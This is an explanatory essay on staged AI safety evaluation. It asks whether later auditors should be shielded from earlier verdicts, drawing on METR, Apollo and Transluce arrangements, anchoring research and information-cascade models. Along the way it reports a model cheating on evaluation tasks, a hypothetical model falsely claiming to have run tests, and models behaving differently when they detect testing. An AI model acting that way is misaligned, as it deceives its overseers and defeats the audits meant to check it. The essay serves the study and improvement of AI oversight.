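# Should later AI auditors be shielded from earlier evaluation verdicts?

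## How are AI systems evaluated in stages, and what do later auditors see?

Staged evaluation means testing an AI system in successive rounds, usually a quick check and then a deeper audit. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, work this way. Their own staff test a model, outside groups test it briefly before release, and other people or AI models may then spend weeks looking for problems the earlier rounds missed. Part of this later work is red-teaming, in which evaluators act as attackers and try to make the system or its safeguards fail.

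A later auditor is anyone who evaluates a system after someone else has judged it. Later auditors often know the earlier evaluation's verdict, such as a pass, a fail, a score or a risk level. A wrong verdict can be a false assurance, which presents a flawed system as sound, or a false alarm, which presents a sound system as flawed. A second audit is largely meant to catch such errors, so it matters whether knowing the verdict makes them harder to catch. Some older professions have had the same concern and withhold the first examiner's conclusion from the second. Whether AI auditing should do the same depends partly on what later auditors currently see, and when.

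### From internal tests to long audits

The developer's own staff evaluate a model first. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, they ran simulated scenarios, studied the model's internal workings and monitored pilot use, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and takes part in nearly every later stage. The developer's staff have the best access of anyone, but some of their evidence is weaker than an outsider might expect. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model could not automate AI research, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

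Short external tests come next, typically before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through development), in which outside teams apply their own methods. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI developers about their safety practices, that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. METR had relatively little time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement.

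Apollo Research, another evaluation group, thinks that such tests come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developers', might already have done damage inside the company, where staff use new models long before the public does. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester who has only the model cannot inspect. Apollo also worries about evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

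External reviewers also check the argument a developer makes in its risk report about how dangerous its own model is. METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. The Opus 4.6 review reached a first draft in two weeks, and the review on automated research took about seven weeks. In each case, a small METR team could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. For Opus 4.6, the team had the unredacted report and asked for more information on over two dozen points.

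Red-teaming inside a company can be short and narrow, as when one METR staff member spent three weeks on it at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a deeper and broader audit. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved what it could disclose before it wrote the public one. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically rather than follow product launches, so the division between checks before release and audits after it is only approximate.

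A later audit, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work on one question about one company. Auditors can't often repeat work on this scale, which makes it tempting to build each audit on the last.

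### Five layers of earlier information

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron. Before release, its staff spend two days checking Heron for deception, and it passes. An outside team then begins a six-week audit, also for deception. That team can inherit five things from the earlier check.

| Layer | What it holds | In the Heron case |
|---|---|---|
| System and documentation | The model, its tools, notes on its training and intended use | Access to Heron and its chains of thought, and a description of how the company trained it |
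| Methods | What the earlier evaluators did and what they left out | 200 short scenarios in which a lie would help Heron finish a task, with an AI model scoring each answer |
| Raw evidence | Transcripts, logs, individual scores | The 200 transcripts and their scores |
| Findings | Specific flaws or behaviours, without an overall conclusion | In four transcripts Heron claimed to have run a test that it had not run |
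| Verdict | The overall conclusion | "Pass: low risk of deception" |

The auditors cannot work without the first layer. From the methods they learn that every scenario was a single short conversation, so the tests would have missed a lie that Heron keeps up over several days, and such lies are worth looking for. The transcripts let them score the answers again and perhaps discover that the scoring model was lenient. They can also investigate the four false claims further. The "pass" verdict gives them nothing to test. It is somewhat informative, since a competent team reached it, but most of that information is in the other layers, which the auditors can examine themselves. If they have read the verdict and find a fifth false claim in the second week, they may treat it as another example of a flaw that the company has already considered and dismissed. Auditors who had seen the same transcripts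 without the verdict might have suspected a pattern.

The layers are easier to separate in a table than in a real handover. If the company files the four false claims under "minor issues", the heading reveals the verdict. Releasing Heron to the public during the audit reveals it too. Release also produces evidence that no auditor would want to ignore. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion on Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

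For its first review, METR received both raw evidence and earlier verdicts. Anthropic sent sample data from its alignment assessments, which is raw evidence, and the risk report itself, which combines evidence and findings with a verdict. It also sent a draft review of that report by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, in effect a second verdict, and let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had observed in an early checkpoint of the same model.

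Learning how an evaluation was run can change how much an auditor trusts a developer's other results. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic privately told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic thought the model probably performed worse than the published score suggested. This information, which a verdict alone would not have provided, made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the risk report had undetected problems.

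### Blinding, anchoring and confirmation bias

Blinding, or shielding, means keeping a later auditor from learning an earlier verdict, either permanently or until the auditor has recorded a judgment. It is most familiar from drug trials, where patients and often their doctors do not know who is getting the drug. Blinding need not cover all five layers. For example, the Heron team could have access to every transcript without knowing that the earlier verdict was "pass".

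The usual case for shielding later auditors rests on two habits of human judgment. One is anchoring, in which a number or conclusion that people have already seen pulls their judgment towards it, even if it is uninformative. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

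Unlike the wheel, an earlier verdict usually bears on the question, so an auditor can reasonably move some way towards it. The wheel shows that people can be pulled when they have no reason to move, but it doesn't show how much movement towards a competent colleague's verdict is too much.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one already holds. A Heron auditor who expects a pass might stop searching early or double-check only the alarming transcripts.

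Both worries have already come up in AI evaluation, in METR's criticism of the 16-person survey. Anthropic told employees in the opening line that the survey was a main input to "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a safety level in its own framework. The most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing "might anchor employees" towards understating what the model could do. Five respondents still chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again.

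Following up only on the unwelcome answers could reflect confirmation bias, but a careful analyst might do the same with surprising data. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. It rated both the framing and the follow-ups as minor issues, and was more concerned that the lowest answer, "<50% chance", could cover anything from no risk to nearly even odds. It did not measure how much the wording changed people's answers. The episode does show that an expected verdict can enter an evaluation at the first stage, before outsiders are involved.

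### The access arrangements of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 outside evaluators began moving into the companies themselves. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations named AEF-1, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they called on all frontier companies to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access inside a company comes close to that of an employee. They set five conditions:

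- evaluators who are meaningfully independent of the company
- several organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise
- transparency about methods, findings and terms of access
- protection from retaliation for unflattering conclusions
- access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-member team has company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Previously, Anthropic had a general right of veto over METR's earlier 2026 reviews, although METR recorded no use of it.

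In the acceleration assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A later auditor who has only the public version therefore sees METR's verdict but has little of the evidence needed to check it, which is close to the worst combination of the five layers for that auditor.

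OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for quite different work. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers, who analyse what goes on inside a model, and their results are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and OpenAI wants its search to include failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms at length.

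Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. In the description that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims, each a reassuring conclusion, beginning with "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same four topics as open questions, such as whether training incentivizes subversion. The work may turn out identical, but a team asked to test a favourable claim sees a verdict before it starts work, which Apollo's phrasing avoids.

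Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assignment closest to a pure second-stage audit because it will examine OpenAI's own evaluations. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review selected internal alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documentation, in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough. They can also run some of their own tests on the available models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms on access, pay, staff approval, escalation of disputes and redaction, but does not specify whether the team forms its own conclusions before reading OpenAI's. OpenAI could not hide everything, because the team has to see an evaluation to judge its quality, but the team could still score a batch of transcripts before learning how OpenAI had scored them.

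OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but the pilots fall short of it. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce's staff can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Limited access also affects auditors' exposure to earlier verdicts, because when a company chooses which documents to hand over, its summaries and arguments are the easiest to share, while logs, training data and unreleased models are the hardest.

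### What METR had read before it judged

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of how later auditors work with an earlier verdict. The reviews of the pilot report and of Opus 4.6 both date the start of official work to the day Anthropic shared a draft of its risk report. The review on automated research began when Anthropic sent a supplement that included an internal review of the report. All three have an appendix on process, and none mentions a judgment that METR recorded before reading Anthropic's. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had even less opportunity to form an independent view first, because their later, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report.

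The reviewers did have prior knowledge, however. METR had already measured the time horizons of several Claude models, a gauge of how long a software task a model can complete. It had not collected those results for the reviews, but they informed its impressions. A few of its staff had also given informal feedback on earlier drafts before the pilot review began. When METR turned to automated research in March 2026, it had just reached its own verdict on the same model's sabotage risk.

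METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three of these reviews, which could be because Anthropic was right or because its conclusion influenced the reviewers. The details count against simple deference. On Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough and pointed to low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Its evidence included 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way. On automated research, METR at least judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it. It accepted the conclusion but found the argument inadequate, writing that on the original report's evidence alone it "would likely disagree". It agreed because of outside evidence, including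 its own test results and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating whole fields of research.

The acceleration audit is harder to interpret because the earlier verdict was a number. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR, which had the private report, later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. The two quantities are closely related but not the same. METR acknowledged that its estimate was uncertain. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or by 3, and including other developers' models in the main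 calculation lowered the result from 1.9 to 1.4.

A range that wide leaves plenty of room for anchoring. But METR also drew on Anthropic's internal data, and two competent analyses of similar data should produce similar estimates. Only an estimate recorded before METR opened the private report could help distinguish these explanations. METR did not simply defer to Anthropic, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the audit, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

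In the 2025 pilot review, METR used deliberate shielding in one small way. It had given Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, evidently because those who had would be a weaker check on them. By the time of writing, it had conducted one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview proves very little.

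The same checklist also shows what auditors gain from reading a company's claims. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. Because METR had seen this claim, it was able to ask for details. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

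METR already limits which of its staff can see confidential information, which it sorts into six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by codename. During the pilot review, only a small team saw Anthropic's draft at first, and METR later gave its core staff access. Until then, most of the organisation had not seen the draft, so some of those colleagues could in principle have judged the raw evidence without knowing the company's conclusion. METR set these limits to prevent leaks, and its reasons for them don't include reducing bias.

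### What counts as an independent auditor

Public rules increasingly call for independent auditors. Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the models with the gravest potential risks should bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. An Illinois law passed in 2026, SB 315, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. How much these measures bear on shielding depends on what auditors must be independent of.

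The definitions of independence that evaluators and companies use mostly concern money and control, and none of those described here covers what an auditor has read. Anthropic's condition is that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The signatories of the open letter rule out ownership or governance by a frontier company, other significant business with it, and any payment that depends on the findings, and they want evaluators to keep full editorial control. OpenAI's protocols have a heading for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

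*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises, gives a broader definition. It calls evaluation independent when evaluators can exercise judgment over methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, "without undue influence" from developers or infrastructure providers. The paper is about who controls the computing power, model access and test design, though "undue influence" could be stretched to cover a persuasive conclusion that an evaluator sees before the evidence. Its category of "execution without design", in which an evaluator runs tests that others designed, is close to the present question because the evaluator inherits all of the designers' methods, including the blind spots.

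A regulator who adopted the company's or the letter's definition of independence would therefore not limit auditors' exposure to earlier verdicts. An evaluator could meet all five of the letter's conditions and still begin the audit by reading the company's verdict. The letter's access condition even works against shielding by default, because its signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same relevant systems, data and tools as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and those staff can normally read their colleagues' conclusions.

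## How can an earlier verdict mislead a careful auditor?

Suppose the outside team auditing Heron reads that the company's staff passed it, and becomes more confident that Heron is honest. That added confidence may be reasonable. The staff were competent and were looking for deception, so they were less likely to pass a deceptive model than an honest one, which makes their pass evidence of honesty.

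In two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, online workers used an AI model's predictions to help them predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice rounds that bore this out, but in the main task it was right only about 60% of the time. Workers who saw its predictions did worse than an unaided group when the model was wrong and better when it was right, and overall accuracy was about the same. Rastogi and colleagues blamed the worse results on anchoring. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that people who have good reason to think an adviser is 85% accurate should usually follow the advice. Collins also thinks that people with good statistical advice more often make the opposite error and depart from it too much.

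Moving towards an earlier verdict does not by itself show that an auditor is biased. To show bias, a researcher has to know how far the verdict should have moved the auditor, and then show that the auditor moved further. How far it should have moved the auditor depends on how accurate the earlier evaluators were.

Collins's objection is sound about the auditor's own beliefs. But even an auditor who updates perfectly on an earlier verdict can leave the people who rely on the audit worse off, because they usually have that verdict too.

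### The criminalist's paradox

Forensic scientists call this problem the criminalist's paradox, a name from Thompson's *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011). In Thompson's example, an analyst compares a suspect's print with a smudged fingerprint from an object at a crime scene and can't easily tell whether they match. The analyst then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and decides to report a match.

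Confessions are usually true, so a fingerprint analyst who takes them into account will be right more often. But the court will be worse off, because the jury also hears about the confession and treats the fingerprint match as separate confirmation, even though the match is partly based on the confession. If the confession is false, the fingerprint evidence might have exposed it, but now appears to support it.

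A match is stronger evidence when analysts rarely declare one between prints from different people. Thompson supposes that an analyst who knows nothing about the case makes this error once in 10,000 comparisons. If knowing about the confession raises the rate to two in 10,000, the match loses half its value as evidence, and at one in 1,000 it loses 90%. These losses might be somewhat smaller if analysts also declared more correct matches.

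Thompson sees the same pattern in the wrongful conviction of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan, for rape. The jury relied on two pieces of evidence that looked independent. The victim had identified Sutton, and a DNA analyst had reported that the sample could have included his DNA. But the analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing ruled Sutton out.

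Some forensic scientists reply that nobody would want a doctor to make a diagnosis without knowing the patient's history. Thompson answers that whoever makes the final decision, such as a diagnosing doctor or a jury, should weigh everything. A fingerprint analyst supplies one piece of evidence for someone else to weigh, and that piece is most useful when no other evidence has influenced it.

This conflicts with the principle of total evidence, which most philosophers of science accept and by which people should use all the relevant evidence they have. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, argue that the principle fails in such cases, in forensic science and beyond it. They quote Jeff Kukucka's remark that someone with no training could probably match fingerprints with respectable accuracy by repeating whatever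 the DNA test had shown, but that it would be absurd to call that person a fingerprint expert. Sikorski and Gebharter concede that nobody has tested empirically whether this kind of dependence produces worse verdicts in court, and the direct support comes from a simulation.

How far the paradox applies to AI auditing depends on whether the later auditor is more like the analyst or the jury. An auditor who reports to a company's board or a regulator supplies one piece of evidence, since the board or regulator will normally already have the earlier verdict. An auditor who makes the final decision should use all the available evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fall between these cases, since METR stated whether it agreed with Anthropic and its readers could also see Anthropic's conclusions. Sikorski and Gebharter also limit their argument to well-defined procedures with a known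 kind of input. Scoring a batch of transcripts fits that description much better than open-ended red-teaming.

### Counting the same pass twice

A correct audit can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten models of Heron's kind is dangerous, and that the company's quick check passes 30% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Heron passes. The later auditor then finds evidence that is three times as likely if Heron is dangerous as if it is safe. A board decides whether to release Heron.

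Before any test, the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 9. A dangerous model is a third as likely to pass as a safe one, so a pass lowers the odds to 1 to 27. The auditor's evidence then triples them, which brings them back to 1 to 9.

| What the estimate includes | Odds, dangerous to safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The pass | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |
| The pass and the auditor's evidence | 3 to 27 | 10% |
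| The auditor's evidence and the pass counted twice | 3 to 81 | 3.6% |

The auditor knows about the pass, combines it correctly with the new evidence and reports a 10% risk. The board also knows about the pass. If its members assume the 10% reflects the audit alone, they will divide the odds by three a second time and get 3.6%. If the board releases models with a risk below 5%, it would then release Heron when it should have held it back.

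False alarms can do even more damage. The same quick check fails 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a fail multiplies the odds of danger by seven. If Heron had failed and the auditor's evidence had favoured safety 3 to 1, the correct risk would have been 21%, but a board that counted the fail twice would have put it at 64%.

Shielding prevents this double counting. An auditor who did not know about the pass would have reported a 25% risk, and the board could have combined that with the pass to get the correct 10%. In principle, the auditor could have prevented the error just as well without shielding, by reporting either that the new evidence favoured danger 3 to 1 or that the 10% already included the pass.

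Thompson prefers ignorance on the grounds that people can't reliably tell what has influenced them. In one study Thompson describes, people compared four pairs of socks laid out in a row and strongly preferred whichever pair was on the far right. They denied that position had affected them and credited the socks' quality. If auditors are like this, one who has read a passing verdict may sincerely report evidence of 3 to 1 when they would have judged the same transcripts to be 6 to 1 without it, and the board would have no way to undo that.

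### Information cascades

The problem can grow when several evaluators work in turn. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that rational people who decide one after another can settle on the wrong answer even when their combined evidence is enough to get it right. In their example, a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it too, and a referee at a third journal who learns of both rejections has even more reason to do so. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence.

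Their simplest model is easy to apply to audits. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, each evaluator's private evidence is correct 70% of the time, and evaluators publish only "pass" or "fail". The company's staff go first and pass the system, which reveals that their evidence pointed to safety. An outside tester whose evidence also points to safety will pass it too. If the tester's evidence points to danger, it exactly cancels the staff's, and in the model the tester chooses a verdict by tossing a coin.

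An auditor of the same quality then sees both passes and finds evidence of danger. The staff's pass favours safety by 7 to 3. The tester's pass is weaker evidence because it might have been a coin toss, and together the two favour safety by about 3 to 1. The auditor's evidence favours danger by 7 to 3, which leaves a 57% chance that the system is safe, so an auditor who wants to be right will answer "pass". The auditor would have given the same answer if the evidence had pointed to safety, so readers learn nothing about the system from this pass. The next evaluator also has only two informative passes to go on and will pass the system whatever the new evidence shows, so a hundred passes in a row could rest on one team's evidence and a coin toss.

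A long line of such evaluators ends up on the right answer about 75% of the time, according to the formula in the 1992 paper. One evaluator working alone is right 70% of the time, and three who work separately and take a majority vote are right 78% of the time. Adding two shielded colleagues therefore improves accuracy more than adding any number of predecessors who show only their verdicts. As a remedy, the paper briefly suggests hiding the first several people's decisions until all of them have decided.

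Sharing the evidence behind earlier verdicts is an alternative to hiding them. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only earlier decisions with people who also see the evidence behind each one. In the second case, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually becomes almost certain of the truth. Rational auditors who had all the earlier transcripts would learn nothing more from the verdict, so it could neither help nor mislead them. The case for shielding auditors who have the transcripts therefore has to rest on psychology or on how later readers use the audit. Cascades are a greater danger when the verdict is passed on without the evidence, as it was in METR's heavily redacted assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

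#### A better auditor can break the chain

The auditor in this example was no more accurate than the earlier evaluators, which is a strange assumption for a six-week audit that follows a two-day check. Suppose instead that the auditor's evidence is right 90% of the time. One pass from an evaluator who is right 70% of the time favours safety by 7 to 3, but the auditor's evidence favours danger by 9 to 1. Combined, they leave a 79% chance of danger, so the auditor should fail the system. Even a long run of passes from such evaluators would not outweigh the auditor's evidence, because the whole run favours safety by only about 3 to 1, which still leaves a 75% chance of danger.

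The worry therefore depends on how much better the later audit is. It is right to run quick checks before deep audits, and the 1992 paper recommends in general that the least accurate people decide first. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. But a deeper audit is not always more accurate, since the developer's staff go first and have better access. In the model, if their evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the next evaluator immediately defers to them, and so do all the others.

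AI audits also differ from the model in that dangerous systems are presumably rarer than safe ones, and releasing a dangerous system is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one. If only one system in ten is dangerous, and the 90% auditor raises an alarm after an earlier pass, the chance of danger is 30%. An auditor who had to give the more likely answer would say "safe", even though few boards would want to release a system with a 30% chance of being dangerous. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the probability.

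Finer ratings generally help for the same reason, but not always. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review describes a case in which evaluators choose a point on a scale and the penalty grows with the square of the error. With 70% accurate evidence and three options, every evaluator does best to choose the middle one whatever the evidence shows, so nobody learns anything from earlier choices. With five options, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluation scheme with "low", "medium" and "high" risk could have the same problem as the three-option case if evaluators treat "medium" as the safe choice.

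In the simple model, a cascade does no harm when there are only two evaluators. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) point out in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that the second evaluator can infer the first one's evidence from the decision and so has all the available information. The cascade harms whoever comes afterwards, such as a regulator reading both reports or a team repeating the audit a year later. Cascades are therefore a weak argument for shielding in a one-off evaluation with a single follow-up, but a stronger one in recurring audits, where each team builds on the last.

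### Why two auditors miss the same flaw

A second audit is useful only if it catches flaws that the first one missed. Suppose that each of two auditors misses a share *p* of the flaws in a system, and that ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both auditors always miss the same ones. The share that escapes both is

Pr(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is what two unrelated auditors would miss, and the second is the price of their similarity. A related formula from survey sampling converts a group of *n* equally correlated auditors into an effective number of independent ones:

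effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If each auditor misses 20% of flaws, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Flaws that two auditors both miss | Effective number of auditors in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a group of auditors of any size provides no more information than two independent auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply both formulas to AI auditing. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. They caution that the judges scored text, so the figure may not transfer to audits.

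Reading the same verdict can correlate auditors' errors, but shielding removes only that source of correlation. Auditors who use the same AI model to score transcripts will tend to miss the same problems the model misses. If the outside team, like the company's staff, tests Heron only with short conversations, it will miss the same long-running lies whether or not it has seen the staff's "pass" verdict. Shielding the team from the staff's methods could increase the correlation, because the team would not know which tests to avoid repeating.

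Some flaws are also hard to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a classic software engineering experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard for every program, so programs with no code in common can still fail on the same ones. Auditors who work independently can presumably miss the same flaws for the same reason.

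A company that hides the earlier verdict but leaves everything else the same may gain very little. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a verdict, a scoring model and a set of methods. Together they would miss 12% of flaws. If hiding the verdict lowered the correlation to 0.4, that share would fall to 10.4%. If a different scoring model and different tests lowered the correlation to 0.1 instead, the share would fall to 5.6%. These correlations are invented, and in practice hiding the verdict could help more than changing the model and tests.

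Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- who controls and pays the auditor
- how many technical components, such as the underlying AI model, the auditor shares with the system under audit
- how easily someone could have altered the evidence without detection

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it uses the audited system's own model and relies on that system's account of itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using an AI agent from the same model family and the provider's logs would find and report 5.9% of the missed faults in two of four categories and none in the other two. An external audit with different technology and tamper-resistant records would find and report 77% to 90%, depending on the category. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived all these percentages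 from values they assumed, and they measured no actual audits.

Like the definitions of independence that companies and evaluators use, the grading scheme doesn't cover what an auditor has read. Anyone using it to decide on shielding would have to add a fourth scale for that.

### Searching less after a pass

An earlier verdict can also change how hard auditors look, even if they make no error of judgment. In the Heron example, the pass lowers the risk from 10% to 3.6%, so a day of searching is only about a third as likely to uncover danger. Auditors with other systems to examine have good reason to spend the day elsewhere. A review by Bikhchandani and colleagues concludes that when people decide in sequence, later ones eventually stop gathering evidence if it takes even a little effort or money.

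The board may not know that the auditor searched less after seeing the earlier pass. Suppose that a full audit would find a dangerous model's problem 80% of the time, and a half-hearted one 40% of the time. After the pass, a clean result from a full audit lowers the risk that the model is dangerous to 0.7%, but a clean result from a half-hearted one lowers it only to 2.2%. A board that mistook the half-hearted audit for a full one would underestimate the risk by a factor of three. Confirmation bias could shorten the search further.

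Reduced effort is harder to correct than double counting. An auditor who counted the earlier pass as evidence can say so, and the board can discount it, but no one can recover evidence the auditor never collected. Auditors could at least report how long they searched and what they tried, so readers don't mistake a short search for a thorough one.

### Contradicting a respected evaluator

Auditors may also privately reach the right conclusion and not report it. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who ignore what they know and copy one another's investments because they want to look able. In the model, able managers tend to see the same part of the truth and therefore make the same mistakes, while less able ones see only noise. A manager who contradicts a predecessor therefore risks looking less able, whereas one who agrees and turns out to be wrong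 can "share the blame" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides).

In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the motive is more general than Scharfstein and Stein had thought, and can arise even if able people don't make the same mistakes. It is usually enough that the evidence so far leans one way, because someone who wants to look right will then predict whatever already seems likely. They also distinguish this reputational herding from information cascades, since either can occur without the other. An auditor in a cascade believes that the earlier verdict is probably right, while an auditor who herds for reputation may endorse it despite thinking it is wrong.

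Better evidence or training about bias would therefore do little for an auditor who fears looking foolish beside another evaluator. Shielding would help more directly, because auditors cannot adjust a report to match a verdict they haven't seen. The fear may be stronger in AI auditing than in investment, where profits eventually show who was right. Nobody may ever learn whether Heron was deceptive, which would leave agreement with respected colleagues as one of the few visible signs of competence. The open letter on embedded evaluators calls for protection from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, but retaliation is a different pressure from this fear.

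Red-teamers may feel the opposite temptation, because their reputations rest largely on finding what others missed. A famous evaluator's "pass" could encourage them to search harder or exaggerate a minor flaw. Neither economic model includes that incentive, and theory alone cannot show which incentive is stronger among people who audit AI systems.

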